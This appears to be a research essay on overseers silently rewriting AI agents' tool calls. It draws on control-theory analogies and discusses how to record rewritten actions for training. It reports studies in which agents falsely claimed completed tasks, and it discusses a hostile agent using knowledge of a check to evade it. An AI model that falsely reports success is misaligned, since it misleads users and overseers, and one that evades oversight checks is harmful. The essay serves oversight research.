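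RTK's developers had dealt with related faults before. The changes listed for version 0.38.0, released on April 29, include a fix for false negatives in `grep` (RTK, 2026). On May 21, six days before the issue, *fix(find): passthrough safe native predicates* (danmunoz, 2026) proposed handing read-only searches that RTK can't parse to the ordinary `find`. That would have corrected the agent's `-path` search, but it would not have restored the full path in the search for "copywriting", because RTK would still have shortened the output of searches by name and type. The proposal was still open on May 24, and it is unclear whether RTK later adopted it.

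According to danmunoz, unsupported searches fail with an error, and the agent then has to run the command again. *rtk may fail with complex Shell commands* (2026) shows such an error for a search with many alternative conditions. The message states the limitation and advises using `find` directly. An agent that gets this message loses a turn but learns why its search failed. The `-path` search seems to have passed the check that produces the message.

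### What an empty result does to a belief

Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a file exists. A search always comes back empty if the file doesn't exist, and it misses an existing file 2% of the time. *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* (2026) lists ordinary reasons for a miss, such as an index that lags behind its source, a query sent to the wrong repository and a truncated listing. By Bayes' rule, an empty result should lower the agent's belief to

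P(exists | empty) = (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.016 / 0.216 ≈ 7%.

If the overseer has replaced the search with one that can never find the file, the result will be empty whether or not the file exists. The empty result is then no evidence about the file, so the agent should still think it 80% likely that the file exists, but it has lowered its estimate by 73 percentage points, to 7%.

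An agent could allow for this possibility. If it gives a 10% chance to such a rewrite, the probability of an empty result when the file exists rises to 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118. Its belief after the search is then

(0.8 × 0.118) / (0.8 × 0.118 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.0944 / 0.2944 ≈ 32%.

The empty result also makes a rewrite look more likely, raising its probability from 10% to about 34%.

The gap widens if the agent searches again to be sure. The table assumes that ordinary misses are independent and that the overseer rewrites either both searches or neither.

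| What the agent assumes | Belief after one empty search | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Searches always run as written | 7% | 0.2% |
| There is a 10% chance that the overseer rewrites them | 32% | 29% |
| The overseer certainly rewrites them | 80% | 80% |

After two failed searches, an agent that never considers rewriting becomes almost certain that the file is absent, even if neither search could have found it. An agent that allows for rewriting hardly changes its mind after the second failed search, because the same fault could explain both results.

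Constant suspicion also causes errors. When nobody is rewriting its actions, the suspicious agent estimates 32% when it should estimate 7%, and it wastes effort looking for files that aren't there. An agent that is notified of each rewrite can use the right number whether or not rewriting occurs. This comparison doesn't establish whether agents would suspect rewriting without being notified.

An agent that is wrongly confident that something is missing can do damage. In *grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths*, a user of Google's developer forum reported that a search tool wrongly returned no results, and that the agent took existing code to be missing and began inventing or destroying code. No overseer was involved, but a silently rewritten search could mislead an agent in the same way.

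### Silent and loud divergence

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to measure differences between proposed and executed actions, and it concerns accidental ones. A command passes through several pieces of software between the model and the program that executes it. Each may parse the text again and drop a quotation mark, merge two backslashes into one or cut off the end. The study compared what agents had sent with what each piece of software received.

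A divergence is a difference between what the agent wrote and what ran that changes the action, not just the text. It is silent if the result the agent reads has no error flag and no message about parsing or quoting. Otherwise it is loud. "Silent" here describes the result, not the overseer, so a silent rewrite can cause a loud divergence. For example, *bug(rewrite): false positives for systemctl, make; next build drops subcommand arg* (2026) describes how RTK changed a working `make build` to `rtk make build`, a command that didn't exist, and the agent got a confusing error.

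Yang and colleagues replayed 47,828 shell calls that six developers' agents had made on Windows at one company, stopping just before execution. About a quarter of the calls had features, such as backslash pairs or long text, that put them at risk of being changed. Of those, 10.0% changed before execution, or about 2.5% of all calls. For Claude Code's Bash tool, 12.0% of at-risk calls changed.

These rates probably don't apply elsewhere. On Linux, commands that an agent program passed to the shell as an argument always arrived intact. In two outside developers' Windows sessions, only 7 of 657 at-risk calls changed, all silently.

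Whether the agent saw an error depended largely on the kind of change. When Claude Code's Bash tool merged backslash pairs, the wrong action ran with no reported error in 535 of 663 cases (80.7%). When the tool cut commands short, all 11 that ran failed with an error.

After a loud divergence, the agent knows that something went wrong but not what. In the production sessions, 426 calls failed with a parse error from Bash or Python, and in 306 of them the agent's text had been valid until other software changed it. In all 306, the error message described the fault as if it were in the agent's own text, so an agent may blame itself as well as its environment and try to correct a command that was right. The agents got 162 of the 306 calls to work by retrying, which took two to eight steps. They gave up on 30 after retries and didn't retry the other 114.

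Yang and colleagues also asked 13 models to make a Git commit with a message containing quotation marks. Every model wrote a correct command, but the way the agent program started PowerShell altered it. Only 1 of 39 runs produced the intended message, and in 19 the agent wrongly said it had completed the task.

In a broader set of tests, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs (70%) as completed. Altered commands can't account for all of these reports, because agents often falsely claim success even when nothing has interfered. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted such claims in simulated customer-service tasks. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks. False claims may be rarer in telecom because the simulated customer can check the state independently. Advani notes that one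 such setting isn't enough to prove this. The explanation does fit the "/tmp" example, where the user could have exposed the error by looking in the real directory.

A small comparison better isolates the effect of altered commands. When software typed commands into an interactive Linux shell, the shell treated some exclamation marks as references to earlier commands. This problem occurred in 26 runs with two models, and 5 of those runs ended in a false report of success, compared with none once the problem was fixed.

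The developers of the repair, called INTACT, first identify which software changes a command, then deliver the command in a form that this software doesn't parse, often in a file. If no form will get the command through unchanged, INTACT rejects it and reports to the agent what didn't run. To test the repair, Yang and colleagues used pairs of tasks that differed in one piece of text, where agents had passed the harmless version and failed the version that triggered a change. They replayed the same recorded actions with INTACT, which fixed 137 of 173 failures in which a command had changed and none of 187 in which no command had changed. Without INTACT, agents used 2.4 times as many tokens per completed task.

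Telling the agent about the change worked much less well. In one condition, the agent saw the command it had sent, the command that was received, and where they differed. Two Qwen2.5 models did not solve significantly more tasks with this information. The information was accurate, but the next command still had to go through the same path.

Disclosure did help many of the models in *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each model wrote one Bash command for each of 56 tasks. The researchers ran each command directly, then ran the same command through one extra parser, much as if it were going to a remote machine. The success rate fell by 55 to 73 percentage points across all eight model configurations. Depending on the configuration, 23% to 47% of failed runs still returned the exit code for success.

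Li and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt that described the extra parser but gave no advice. Six of the eight configurations regained 30 to 61 points, and the other two gained nothing. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that the description also has to be true.

| | Command runs directly | Command goes through the extra parser |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows of no extra parser | 94.6% | 30.4% |
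| Prompt describes the extra parser | 55.4% | 91.1% |

When the prompt described a parser that wasn't there, the model wrote commands for the wrong path and lost almost 40 points. A general warning that "commands may be modified" could do similar harm if most commands run as written. The two studies may differ because the strongest models in *QuoteBench* adapted well, while Yang and colleagues tested disclosure on weaker ones.

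An overseer's deliberate rewrites should usually do less damage than these accidents, because someone has chosen a sensible replacement. But in both cases the agent has to interpret a result without knowing which action produced it.

### When the history and the world disagree

A false belief about one result stays in the agent's history and affects later steps. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They paused agents partway through a task, edited the history or restored a different state of the world, and then let a model continue.

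The first experiment used 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. The grid always kept the wrong value, and only the history varied. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, filled in the next few unfinished entries, and the score is the share they got right.

| What the history contains | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| The agent's mistake, unedited | 50% |
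| The mistake and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The mistake and a note that identifies it and gives the correct value | 66% |
| A false record that the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The models did worse with the false record than with the unedited mistake, even though the false record contained the right answer. One explanation is that they treated the history as a list of finished work and didn't return to an entry that looked done. That can't fully explain the loss, because more of it fell on entries that the edit didn't mention. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part.

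Although the researchers edited the history, their false record resembles an execution-side rewrite more than a history rewrite, because it disagrees with the world.

The second experiment also varied the real outcome of agents' actions. Agents used simulated everyday apps such as email and payments. When an agent wrote to an app's database, the researchers independently chose whether the write took effect and whether the agent read a success or failure message.

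| | Message of success | Message of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The write took effect | 49% of tasks completed | 38% |
| The write did not take effect | 28% | 45% |

The models did about equally well in the two cases where the message was true, even though in one of them the write still had to be done. They did worst when the message falsely reported that the write had succeeded. An overseer creates this situation when it drops a write or sends it elsewhere and returns the usual confirmation. When the message falsely reported failure, Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated a write that had already succeeded. In tasks where the write added a database row, it added the row again in 51% of these runs, compared with 4% after a true success message. If the write were a payment, the overseer's false message would have caused a second payment.

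Six of the eight models that Pakhomov and colleagues tried in this experiment showed the pattern clearly, and only GPT-4o mini showed no sign of it at a looser threshold. The exact effect sizes are less certain. The failure message also included an explicit statement that no data had changed, so it gave the models more information than the success message did. In the grid experiment, the true note and the false record differed in who seemed to be speaking as well as in whether they were true, and a step limit cut off 71% of the runs.

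Both experiments support giving the agent a true account of the effects of its actions. By that standard, a history rewrite should be better than an execution-side rewrite because its record matches what actually happened, but neither experiment tested a history rewrite.

### Whether the result still answers the agent's question

A rewrite does no harm to the agent's picture of the world if the agent can still learn from the result what it was trying to find out. An agent runs a search to find out whether something exists and where. When it writes content, it also needs to find out whether the content is now in the place it specified, and an ordinary empty output indicates that it is.

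INTACT changes how almost every long command reaches the shell, but it passes this test because the program still carries out the action the agent wrote. Most rewrites by an overseer pass for only some questions.

| Rewrite | A question the result still answers | A question it can answer falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a 30-second time limit | What does this two-second command print? | Does this long computation ever finish? |
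| Redirecting `/tmp` to `/tmp/sandbox` | Can I store some text and read it back? | Is the backup where I told the user it would be? |
| Shortening a build log | Did the build succeed? | Did the build print any warning about this file? |
| Shortening the output of `find` | Is there a folder with this name? | What is its full path? |
| Redirecting a read of `.env` to an empty file | Can I open the file? | Does the project have any passwords set? |

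An overseer sees the command but often not what the agent is trying to find out. The RTK issue suggests sorting commands by type instead. Under its proposal, shortening the output of builds, tests and logs is usually worthwhile, but `find`, `grep`, `rg` and `ls` should run as written unless RTK can guarantee an equivalent result. That is a sensible default because an agent normally uses search output to decide what to open next, and the harm from a wrong "no match" outweighs the benefit of saving tokens.

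Sorting by type works less well for writes, because the question can change after the command has run. The redirected backup was harmless while Claude only counted its lines, but it became harmful when a script or the user needed the file at its stated path, which could be hours after the session ended. An overseer can keep its redirections consistent for the agent's later commands but not for other people and programs, so a redirected write calls for a notice whenever the file may outlast the task.

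## How control engineers keep a controller informed

No motor or valve can deliver everything a controller might command, so control engineers dealt with the gap between proposed and executed actions long before anyone built agents from language models. They usually feed the executed command back into the controller, because a controller that works from the command it sent when a different one ran goes on to send worse commands.

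A controller repeatedly compares a measurement, such as a car's speed, with a target and computes a command for an actuator, the device that moves the machine. If the command exceeds what the actuator can deliver, the actuator delivers its maximum, which engineers call saturation. The command corresponds to the proposed action, and the actuator's output corresponds to the executed action. Nobody decides to change the command, but saturation affects the controller in the same way as a silent rewrite.

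### How an unreported limit causes windup

Åström and Murray's standard textbook *Feedback Systems* (2020) cites a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in the refining, chemical and paper industries, which found that 97% used a design called PID. The "I" stands for integral, a running sum of past errors. A controller that reacts only to the present error usually stops short of its target. On a hill, for example, such a cruise control would add throttle only while the car was too slow, so the car would settle below the set speed. The integral term keeps increasing the throttle until the error is gone.

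Summing the error over time works as long as a lasting error means the commands have been too weak. During saturation, the error lasts because the actuator can't do more, but the sum keeps growing. This causes integrator windup, in which the controller overshoots the target and stays beyond it until errors in the opposite direction bring the sum back down.

Suppose a carriage starts at position 0 and has to reach 10. At each step the controller measures the error e, adds it to a sum S and commands a move of 0.5e + 0.1S. The motor can move the carriage at most 1 per step in either direction. The table compares an ordinary controller with one that freezes S, leaving out the current error, whenever the command exceeds the motor's limit.

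| Step | Ordinary sum | Ordinary command | Position after step | Frozen sum | Command with frozen sum | Position after step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.0 | 1 | 0 | 6.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | 6.4 | 2 | 0 | 5.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 6.7 | 3 | 0 | 4.8 | 3 |
| 4 | 34 | 6.9 | 4 | 0 | 4.2 | 4 |
| … | | | | | | |
| 9 | 54 | 6.4 | 9 | 0 | 1.2 | 9 |
| 10 | 55 | 6.0 | 10 | 1 | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| 11 | 55 | 5.5 | 11 | 1.4 | 0.34 | 9.94 |
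| 12 | 54 | 4.9 | 12 | 1.46 | 0.18 | 10.12 |

For nine steps the motor moves the carriage by 1 in both runs, so only the sums differ. When the ordinary controller reaches the target, its sum is 55. The next command is 5.5 even though the error is zero, so the carriage keeps moving at full speed. The command doesn't return to the motor's range until step 17, when the carriage peaks at 16.4. The carriage then takes another ten steps to come back within half a unit of the target. With the frozen sum, it peaks at about 10.2.

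Both controllers received the correct position at every step, so accurate measurements alone don't prevent windup. The ordinary controller lacked only the information that its commands weren't being carried out as sent.

Åström and Murray simulate the same fault in a cruise control. A car meets a hill so steep that the throttle opens fully. The car returns to its target speed after about 25 seconds, but by then the sum is so large that the throttle stays fully open. The car speeds well past the target and doesn't settle until about 40 seconds.

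### What each remedy needs to know

Conditional integration freezes the controller's sum of past errors while the limit is changing its command, so the controller needs to know only whether the limit changed the command. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois apply this method to an electric motor, where it prevents large overshoots. Many versions also use the direction of the error, so that the controller still adds errors that would bring the command back within the limit.

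Back-calculation uses the size of the change. After each step, the controller subtracts its own command from the executed one, multiplies the difference by a chosen factor and adds the result to the integral term, which in the carriage example is 0.1S. With a factor of 1, the controller first commands 6, the motor moves 1, and the controller subtracts 5 from the integral term. Its next commands, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, stay close to what the motor can do, so the controller can slow down as soon as the error requires it. The carriage passes the target by less than 0.01, though it approaches more slowly and has reached only 8.3 after nine steps.

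Some controllers can't measure everything they need and include a state estimator, which engineers also call an observer. The estimator predicts the machine's state from its last estimate and the command, then corrects the prediction with a measurement. In the notation of Johansson, in *Actuator saturation and anti wind-up*, a lecture at KTH in Stockholm, the estimate x̂ changes at the rate

Ax̂ + Bu + K(y − ŷ),

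where A and B describe how the machine behaves, u is the input, y is the measured output, ŷ is the predicted output and K sets the strength of the correction. During saturation, an estimator that uses the controller's command for u simulates a machine that is doing something else.

Suppose an estimator for the carriage moves each prediction halfway toward the measured position. Starting from 0, the controller commands a move of 6 and the motor moves 1. If the estimator receives the command, it predicts 6, reads 1 and arrives at 3.5, which is 2.5 too high. If each later command also exceeds the executed one by 5, the error grows to 3.75, then to about 4.4, and approaches 5, even though every reading is accurate. If the estimator receives the executed command instead, it predicts 1 and is right from the first step. After an execution-side rewrite, an agent makes the same mistake as the first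 estimator because it predicts from the action it issued, not the one that was executed.

The repair replaces one term, the commanded input, with the executed input. In Johansson's simulations of a positioning motor, the original controller became unstable after large changes of target, while the repaired controller stayed stable and overshot less. Johansson adds that the repair alone doesn't guarantee stability when a machine keeps moving in and out of saturation.

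Back-calculation and the repaired estimator need the same information, because a controller can calculate the executed command from its own command and the difference between the two. Neither method needs a sensor on the actuator. Åström and Murray build a model of the actuator's limits into the controller, which uses the model to calculate the executed command.

A fixed model of the limits is not enough when a person takes over. Many industrial controllers have a manual mode, in which an operator sets the actuator directly while the controller keeps computing unused commands. If the controller's integral term kept growing during this time, the machine would jolt when the operator switched back to automatic control. In Åström and Murray's design, the controller receives the operator's command and adjusts its integral term until its own output follows that command. An operator's takeover is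 closer to an overseer's rewrite than saturation is, because the controller can't predict what the operator will do and has to receive the command.

### Safety filters

A safety filter changes commands on purpose. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a common form that makes the smallest change that keeps the machine safe. If the controller proposes the command k(x) in state x, the filter runs the command u that solves

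minimize ½‖u − k(x)‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here h(x) is a safety margin that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The term ḣ(x, u) is the margin's rate of change under the command u. The function α increases with the margin and is zero when the margin is zero. The condition lets the margin shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. If there is always an available command that meets the condition, h is a control barrier function.

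Suppose a cart moves along a track at whatever speed u the filter sends, and its position x must not exceed 10. The margin h = 10 − x shrinks at the rate u. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5(10 − x).

| Position | Highest speed allowed | Proposed speed | Executed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

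The filter changes nothing until the cart passes position 6. After that, the remaining distance halves about every 1.4 seconds, so the cart approaches 10 without reaching it. If a disturbance pushes the cart to 10.4, the limit becomes −0.2 and the filter moves the cart back toward 10. Ames and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a system never leaves the safe set if its controller's commands always meet the condition.

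A controller behind this filter can wind up just as it can behind a weak motor. If its target is 12, the cart stays near 10, so the error never disappears and the sum keeps growing. Unlike the motor's fixed limit, the filter's limit depends on the cart's position. The controller would need a copy of h, α and the model of the cart to calculate the executed command, so it is simpler for the filter to report what it sent.

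In *Integrator Anti-Windup Design for Servo-Controllers with Position Constraints*, Lavretsky (2025) applies the barrier condition to windup. The design makes the smallest correction to the running sum that brings the command back within the actuator's limits. It keeps stable machines stable during saturation, though they may follow their targets less closely. Lavretsky tested it only in a simulation of an aircraft's pitching motion.

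The cart in the example could stop instantly, but a machine that needs time to stop can still be in a safe position when it is already too late to brake. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), deals with this by planning ahead. At each step, their predictive filter searches for a sequence of commands that keeps the machine within all limits and ends in a state known to be safe, with the first command as close as possible to the proposed one. It runs that first command and then plans again. If it finds no new plan, it continues with the last one it found.

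Suppose a heavier cart is at position 4 with a speed of 3, and can change its speed by at most 1 per step before it moves. The controller proposes a speed of 4. That would take the cart to 8, which is allowed, but its lowest possible speed at the next step would be 3, which would take it to 11, which is not allowed. The filter applies a speed of 3 instead. The cart can then move to 7, then 9, then 10, and stop there.

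The guarantee depends on the filter's model of the machine. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second calculation that always has a solution and steers the machine back toward states where the filter works.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 paper also contains the best argument for leaving a controller uninformed. They treat the machine and its filter as one "safe system", to which an engineer can attach any learning algorithm. For a controller whose model describes this combined system, a command of 2 at position 9 simply means a speed of 0.5, and nothing about that is false. (What a learning algorithm should store in such a case is a question about training records.)

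The argument requires the filter to respond the same way whenever the controller sees the same state. The paper's own filter doesn't quite meet this requirement, because its response depends on a plan the controller can't see when it finds no new one. The `/tmp` callback fails more plainly. An agent could learn that `/tmp` means `/tmp/sandbox` on its machine, but only if Python scripts and the Write tool followed the same rule as Bash commands.

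### Supervisors that disable events

Another branch of control theory mostly avoids replacing actions. Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* surveys this branch, which studies machines whose behavior is a sequence of events instead of a changing number. In one example, a machine can be idle, working or down, and the events are starting a job, finishing it, breaking down and completing a repair.

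A Ramadge–Wonham supervisor observes events and decides which ones may happen next. It can disable controllable events, such as the start of a job, but it has to allow uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) explains that the machine itself then determines which enabled event occurs. This is the event-based counterpart of action masking, so the recorded event is always the one that took place.

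A supervisor can enforce a rule only if no uncontrollable event can break it. Suppose a machine must never break down while the repair crew is away. The supervisor can't disable a breakdown, so it has to disable the start of a job whenever the crew is away. A supervisor may also have to remember how the machine reached its current state. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) gives the example of a robot with a faulty motor drive that must not turn right twice in a row. The supervisor forbids a right turn at a given spot if the robot arrived there by turning right, and allows it otherwise.

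Many real controllers do more than disable events, so Reniers and Cai also let the supervisor force them. Forcing an event pre-empts others that the supervisor couldn't have disabled, as when closing a valve prevents a tank from overflowing. The supervisor can therefore enforce some additional rules. But if it can already disable every event, forcing adds no enforceable rules, which fits Ray's result on substitution. An agent's overseer can usually disable every tool call.

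Even a forced event appears in the sequence as the event that occurred. Neither version of the theory includes an operation that makes the record show a different event from the one the machine performed.

### Pilots with and without an explanation

Filters can also sit between a person and a machine. Unlike a controller, a person can try to work out what is happening. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2024 test of such a filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet. The filter sends the aircraft a weighted average of the pilot's command and a backup maneuver, with weight λ on the backup. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. As the aircraft approaches a limit, λ rises toward 1. If the pilot commands 3 g, the backup maneuver calls for 1 g and λ is 0.25, the aircraft receives a command of 2.5 g.

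In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the filter enforced limits on altitude, airspace and acceleration. The pilot knew about the filter and repeatedly tried to exceed the limits, as the tests required. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and airspace limits but exceeded the acceleration limit by fractions of a g, because its response was more complex than the filter's model assumed.

When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the filter. Knowing about the filter doesn't remove this oscillation, because it comes from blending the pilot's commands with the filter's. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced it by giving the pilot less authority near the limit, but they put a higher priority on leaving the pilot some control.

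The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when pilots don't have an explanation for an automated system's actions. The aircraft had a system called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. Each time the crew brought the nose back up, MCAS pushed it down again, until the aircraft crashed and all 189 people on board died.

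Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. In their 2019 final report, Indonesia's accident investigators listed the lack of guidance on the system among the crash's contributing factors. A US House committee that investigated the aircraft's design and certification concluded in 2020 that Boeing had concealed the system's existence from pilots.

MCAS was not a silent rewrite in the strict sense, because it didn't replace the pilots' commands. When a pilot pulled back on the control column, the elevators moved as usual, while MCAS moved the stabilizer against them. The pilots could see this happening, since wheels beside them turn whenever the stabilizer moves, but they had to choose a response without knowing the cause.

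A notice helps only if the recipient has enough time and control to act on it. Silence was only part of the problem with MCAS, which also relied on a single sensor and could act again after each correction. Boeing had told airlines about the system by the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. That crew switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, as the procedure required, but couldn't restore the aircraft's balance by hand.

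### What carries over to language-model agents

Control engineers feed the executed command into the part of the controller that carries information forward, such as a running sum or state estimator. A language-model agent's history has a similar role, because every later step depends on it. The equivalent for an agent is a note beside the tool's result with the action that was executed. A log that only developers see is not enough, because it isn't part of the agent's history.

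An agent could also suffer something like windup. Suppose an overseer silently limits every job to two worker processes. The agent finds the job slow, raises the number from 4 to 8 and then to 32, and leaves 32 in the project's settings. The first time someone runs the job without the overseer, 32 processes start. As with the carriage, the overshoot comes from corrections that piled up while they had no effect. But unlike the carriage's controller, which adds up errors by a fixed formula, an agent may notice that the number makes no difference and look for another cause.

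One bit of information helps an agent less than it helps the carriage. From a note that only mentions a change, Claude would know not to rely on the backup in `/tmp`, but it wouldn't know where the backup is. It would learn both from the executed command.

Developers can also do the equivalent of building the actuator's limits into the controller. If the overseer follows a fixed rule, they can state it once in the agent's instructions, for example that Bash commands naming `/tmp` run in `/tmp/sandbox`. The *QuoteBench* results showed that this statement has to be accurate. If the overseer is itself a model that judges each action separately, no short rule will predict its changes, so the overseer has to report each one, as an operator does when taking manual control.

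Unlike a hostile agent, a controller has no goals concerning its supervisor and can't use information about a limit to get around it, so engineers risk nothing by reporting the executed command to it. An overseer that gives a hostile agent the same information might be taking a risk. The F-16 tests are a closer match to that case, because the pilot knew about the filter and was trying to defeat it. The filter didn't depend on secrecy, since it calculated how much control to leave the pilot from the state of the aircraft, whatever the pilot commanded. An overseer with an equally dependable check could be just as open. Secrecy is more useful to an overseer that an agent can fool, and checks on shell commands rarely have a proof like the one by Ames and colleagues.

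The idea of a nearest safe command doesn't transfer well either. Speeds of 2 and 1.9 are close as numbers and have similar effects. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when actions are separate options instead of points on a scale, it may be impossible to define a distance between them. For shell commands, one could count the characters that differ, but that count is a poor guide to how much their effects differ. Only one character separates `rm -r ./tmp`, which deletes a folder inside the current project, from `rm -r /tmp`, which deletes the system's temporary directory.

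*Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes safety filters for conversation and gives the example of a filter that edits an AI's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The edit is small and sensible, but finding it takes knowledge of kitchens, whereas a filter for a cart only has to do a subtraction. An overseer that rewrites text has to judge what the agent was trying to do, and if it judges wrongly, even a small edit can cause serious harm.

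Finally, a controller usually gets its measurements by a route that the filter doesn't alter. The carriage's position sensor reported the true position whatever the motor had done with the command, and the estimator still settled 5 units off. An agent whose checks pass through the overseer is worse off, because the overseer can alter the results too. In the "/tmp" example, Claude checked its backup through the same callback that had redirected it.

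## What to record for training when the executed action differs

When an overseer changes an agent's action from a to a′, the developer must choose which action to record for training, along with the reward r and next situation s′ that a′ produced. For on-policy learning, the best-supported choice is to record the proposed action, a, and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the overseer changed it. Off-policy methods can also learn from the executed action, a′. The evidence comes from simulated machines, small drones and a strategy game, so applying it to silent rewrites of a language model's commands is an inference.

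### Four possible records

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four records. In the table, c is the size of the penalty.

| Record | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | (s, a, r, s′) | What the policy chose, with the result of what ran |
| Proposed action with a penalty | (s, a, r − c, s′) | The same, but with a lower reward if the overseer changed the action |
| Executed action | (s, a′, r, s′) | What ran, with its own result |
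| Both | (s, a, r − c, s′) and (s, a′, r, s′) | Two records for each changed action |

The proposed-action record is accurate if the overseer counts as part of the agent's environment, as in Wabersich and Zeilinger's "safe system", even though it pairs a with the result of executing a′. Krasowski and colleagues give the transition probabilities for this changed environment. If the overseer accepts a, the probability of reaching s′ is the ordinary one, T(s, a, s′). If it rejects a, the probability is the average of T(s, ã, s′) over the replacements ã that it might choose, weighted by how often it chooses each.

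The same record gives the wrong outcome for action a when there is no overseer. A developer therefore has to decide whether the agent should do well only under this overseer or also without it.

### A two-action example

Many on-policy algorithms use a policy gradient. For each record, they change the policy in proportion to

r ∇ log π(a | s),

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes action a more likely. If the policy itself chose the actions, the average of these updates points toward higher expected reward.

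Suppose there are two actions, a safe one that earns 1 and a dangerous one that would earn −10. A number θ sets the probability of the safe action, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The term ∇ log π is then 1 − p for the safe action and −p for the dangerous one. If the policy picks each action half the time, these are +½ and −½, and a positive update to θ makes the safe action more likely.

Without an overseer, the agent earns −4.5 on average, and the average update is a strong push toward safety:

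½ × 1 × ½ + ½ × (−10) × (−½) = 2.75.

Now suppose an overseer replaces every dangerous action with the safe one, so every step earns 1. If the developer records the proposed action, the average update is

½ × 1 × ½ + ½ × 1 × (−½) = 0.

The agent never learns the difference between the two actions, because proposing either one earns the same reward under this overseer. Individual updates of +½ and −½ may make the policy drift, but nothing steers it toward safety. If the agent still picks each action half the time when someone removes the overseer, it will earn −4.5 on average.

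With a penalty of 2 for each swap, a dangerous proposal earns 1 − 2 = −1, and the average update becomes

½ × 1 × ½ + ½ × (−1) × (−½) = 0.5.

This pushes the policy toward safety, but the strength of the push depends only on the penalty. The −10 doesn't enter the calculation because the dangerous action never ran. Matching the push of 2.75 would take a penalty of 11, which the developer could calculate only by knowing what reward the dangerous action would have received.

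If the developer records the executed action, every record contains the safe action and a reward of 1, whatever the agent proposed. Every update is then 1 × ½ = 0.5, so with this reward the method seems to work as well as the penalty. If the safe action earned −1 instead, perhaps because each step takes time, every update would be −1 × ½ = −0.5, which would push the policy away from the safe action and toward one that would earn −10.

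| What the developer records | Average update if safe earns 1 | Average update if safe earns −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0 | 0 |
| Proposed action, penalty of 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Executed action | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both, penalty of 2 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| (No overseer) | +2.75 | +2.25 |

Recording both actions still pushes the agent toward safety here because the penalty outweighs the error from the executed-action record. If the safe action earned less than −2, the error would outweigh the penalty.

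Refusal gives the agent something to learn from without an added penalty. If a refused step earns 0 and the safe action earns 1, the average update is ½ × 1 × ½ + ½ × 0 × (−½) = 0.25, toward safety. The agent loses a turn when it proposes something dangerous, and the reward reflects that loss. A rewrite saves the turn and so removes the signal. (If the safe action earned −1, the agent would learn to prefer being refused, so refusal isn't a complete answer either.)

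Telling the agent about a rewrite doesn't restore the training signal for the rewritten step. The agent can use that information to make better decisions later in the task, but if both proposals lead to the same total reward, the average update for the rewritten step is still zero.

### Why the executed-action rule is biased

The gradient formula assumes that the recorded actions came from π. If they did, the directions cancel on average:

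Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every reward therefore makes no difference on average, and the policy responds only to differences between actions.

Executed actions follow another distribution, μ, and the sum Σ μ(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) is generally not zero. In the example, μ gives the safe action a probability of 1, so the sum is ½. A reward of b on every step then moves the policy by b/2, in a direction that depends on the sign of b, even though the zero point of a reward scale is usually arbitrary.

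Many algorithms subtract a baseline, an estimate of the average reward, before they update. In the two-action example, this would leave zero for every record, so the executed-action rule would not change the policy. But subtracting a baseline doesn't remove the bias in general. Suppose there is a third action, "slow", which is safe but earns 0, and the overseer now replaces the dangerous action with "slow". If the policy picks each of the three equally often, the average reward is ⅓. After subtracting it, "safe" scores +⅔ and "slow" scores −⅓. The table shows the average change in the number that sets each action's probability.

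| What the developer records | Safe | Slow | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | +2/9 | −1/9 | −1/9 |
| Executed action | +2/9 | −2/9 | 0 |

If the training record contains the executed action, training penalizes "slow" both when the policy proposes it and when the overseer substitutes it for a dangerous proposal. The policy then moves away from this harmless action twice as fast as it should and doesn't move away from the dangerous one at all.

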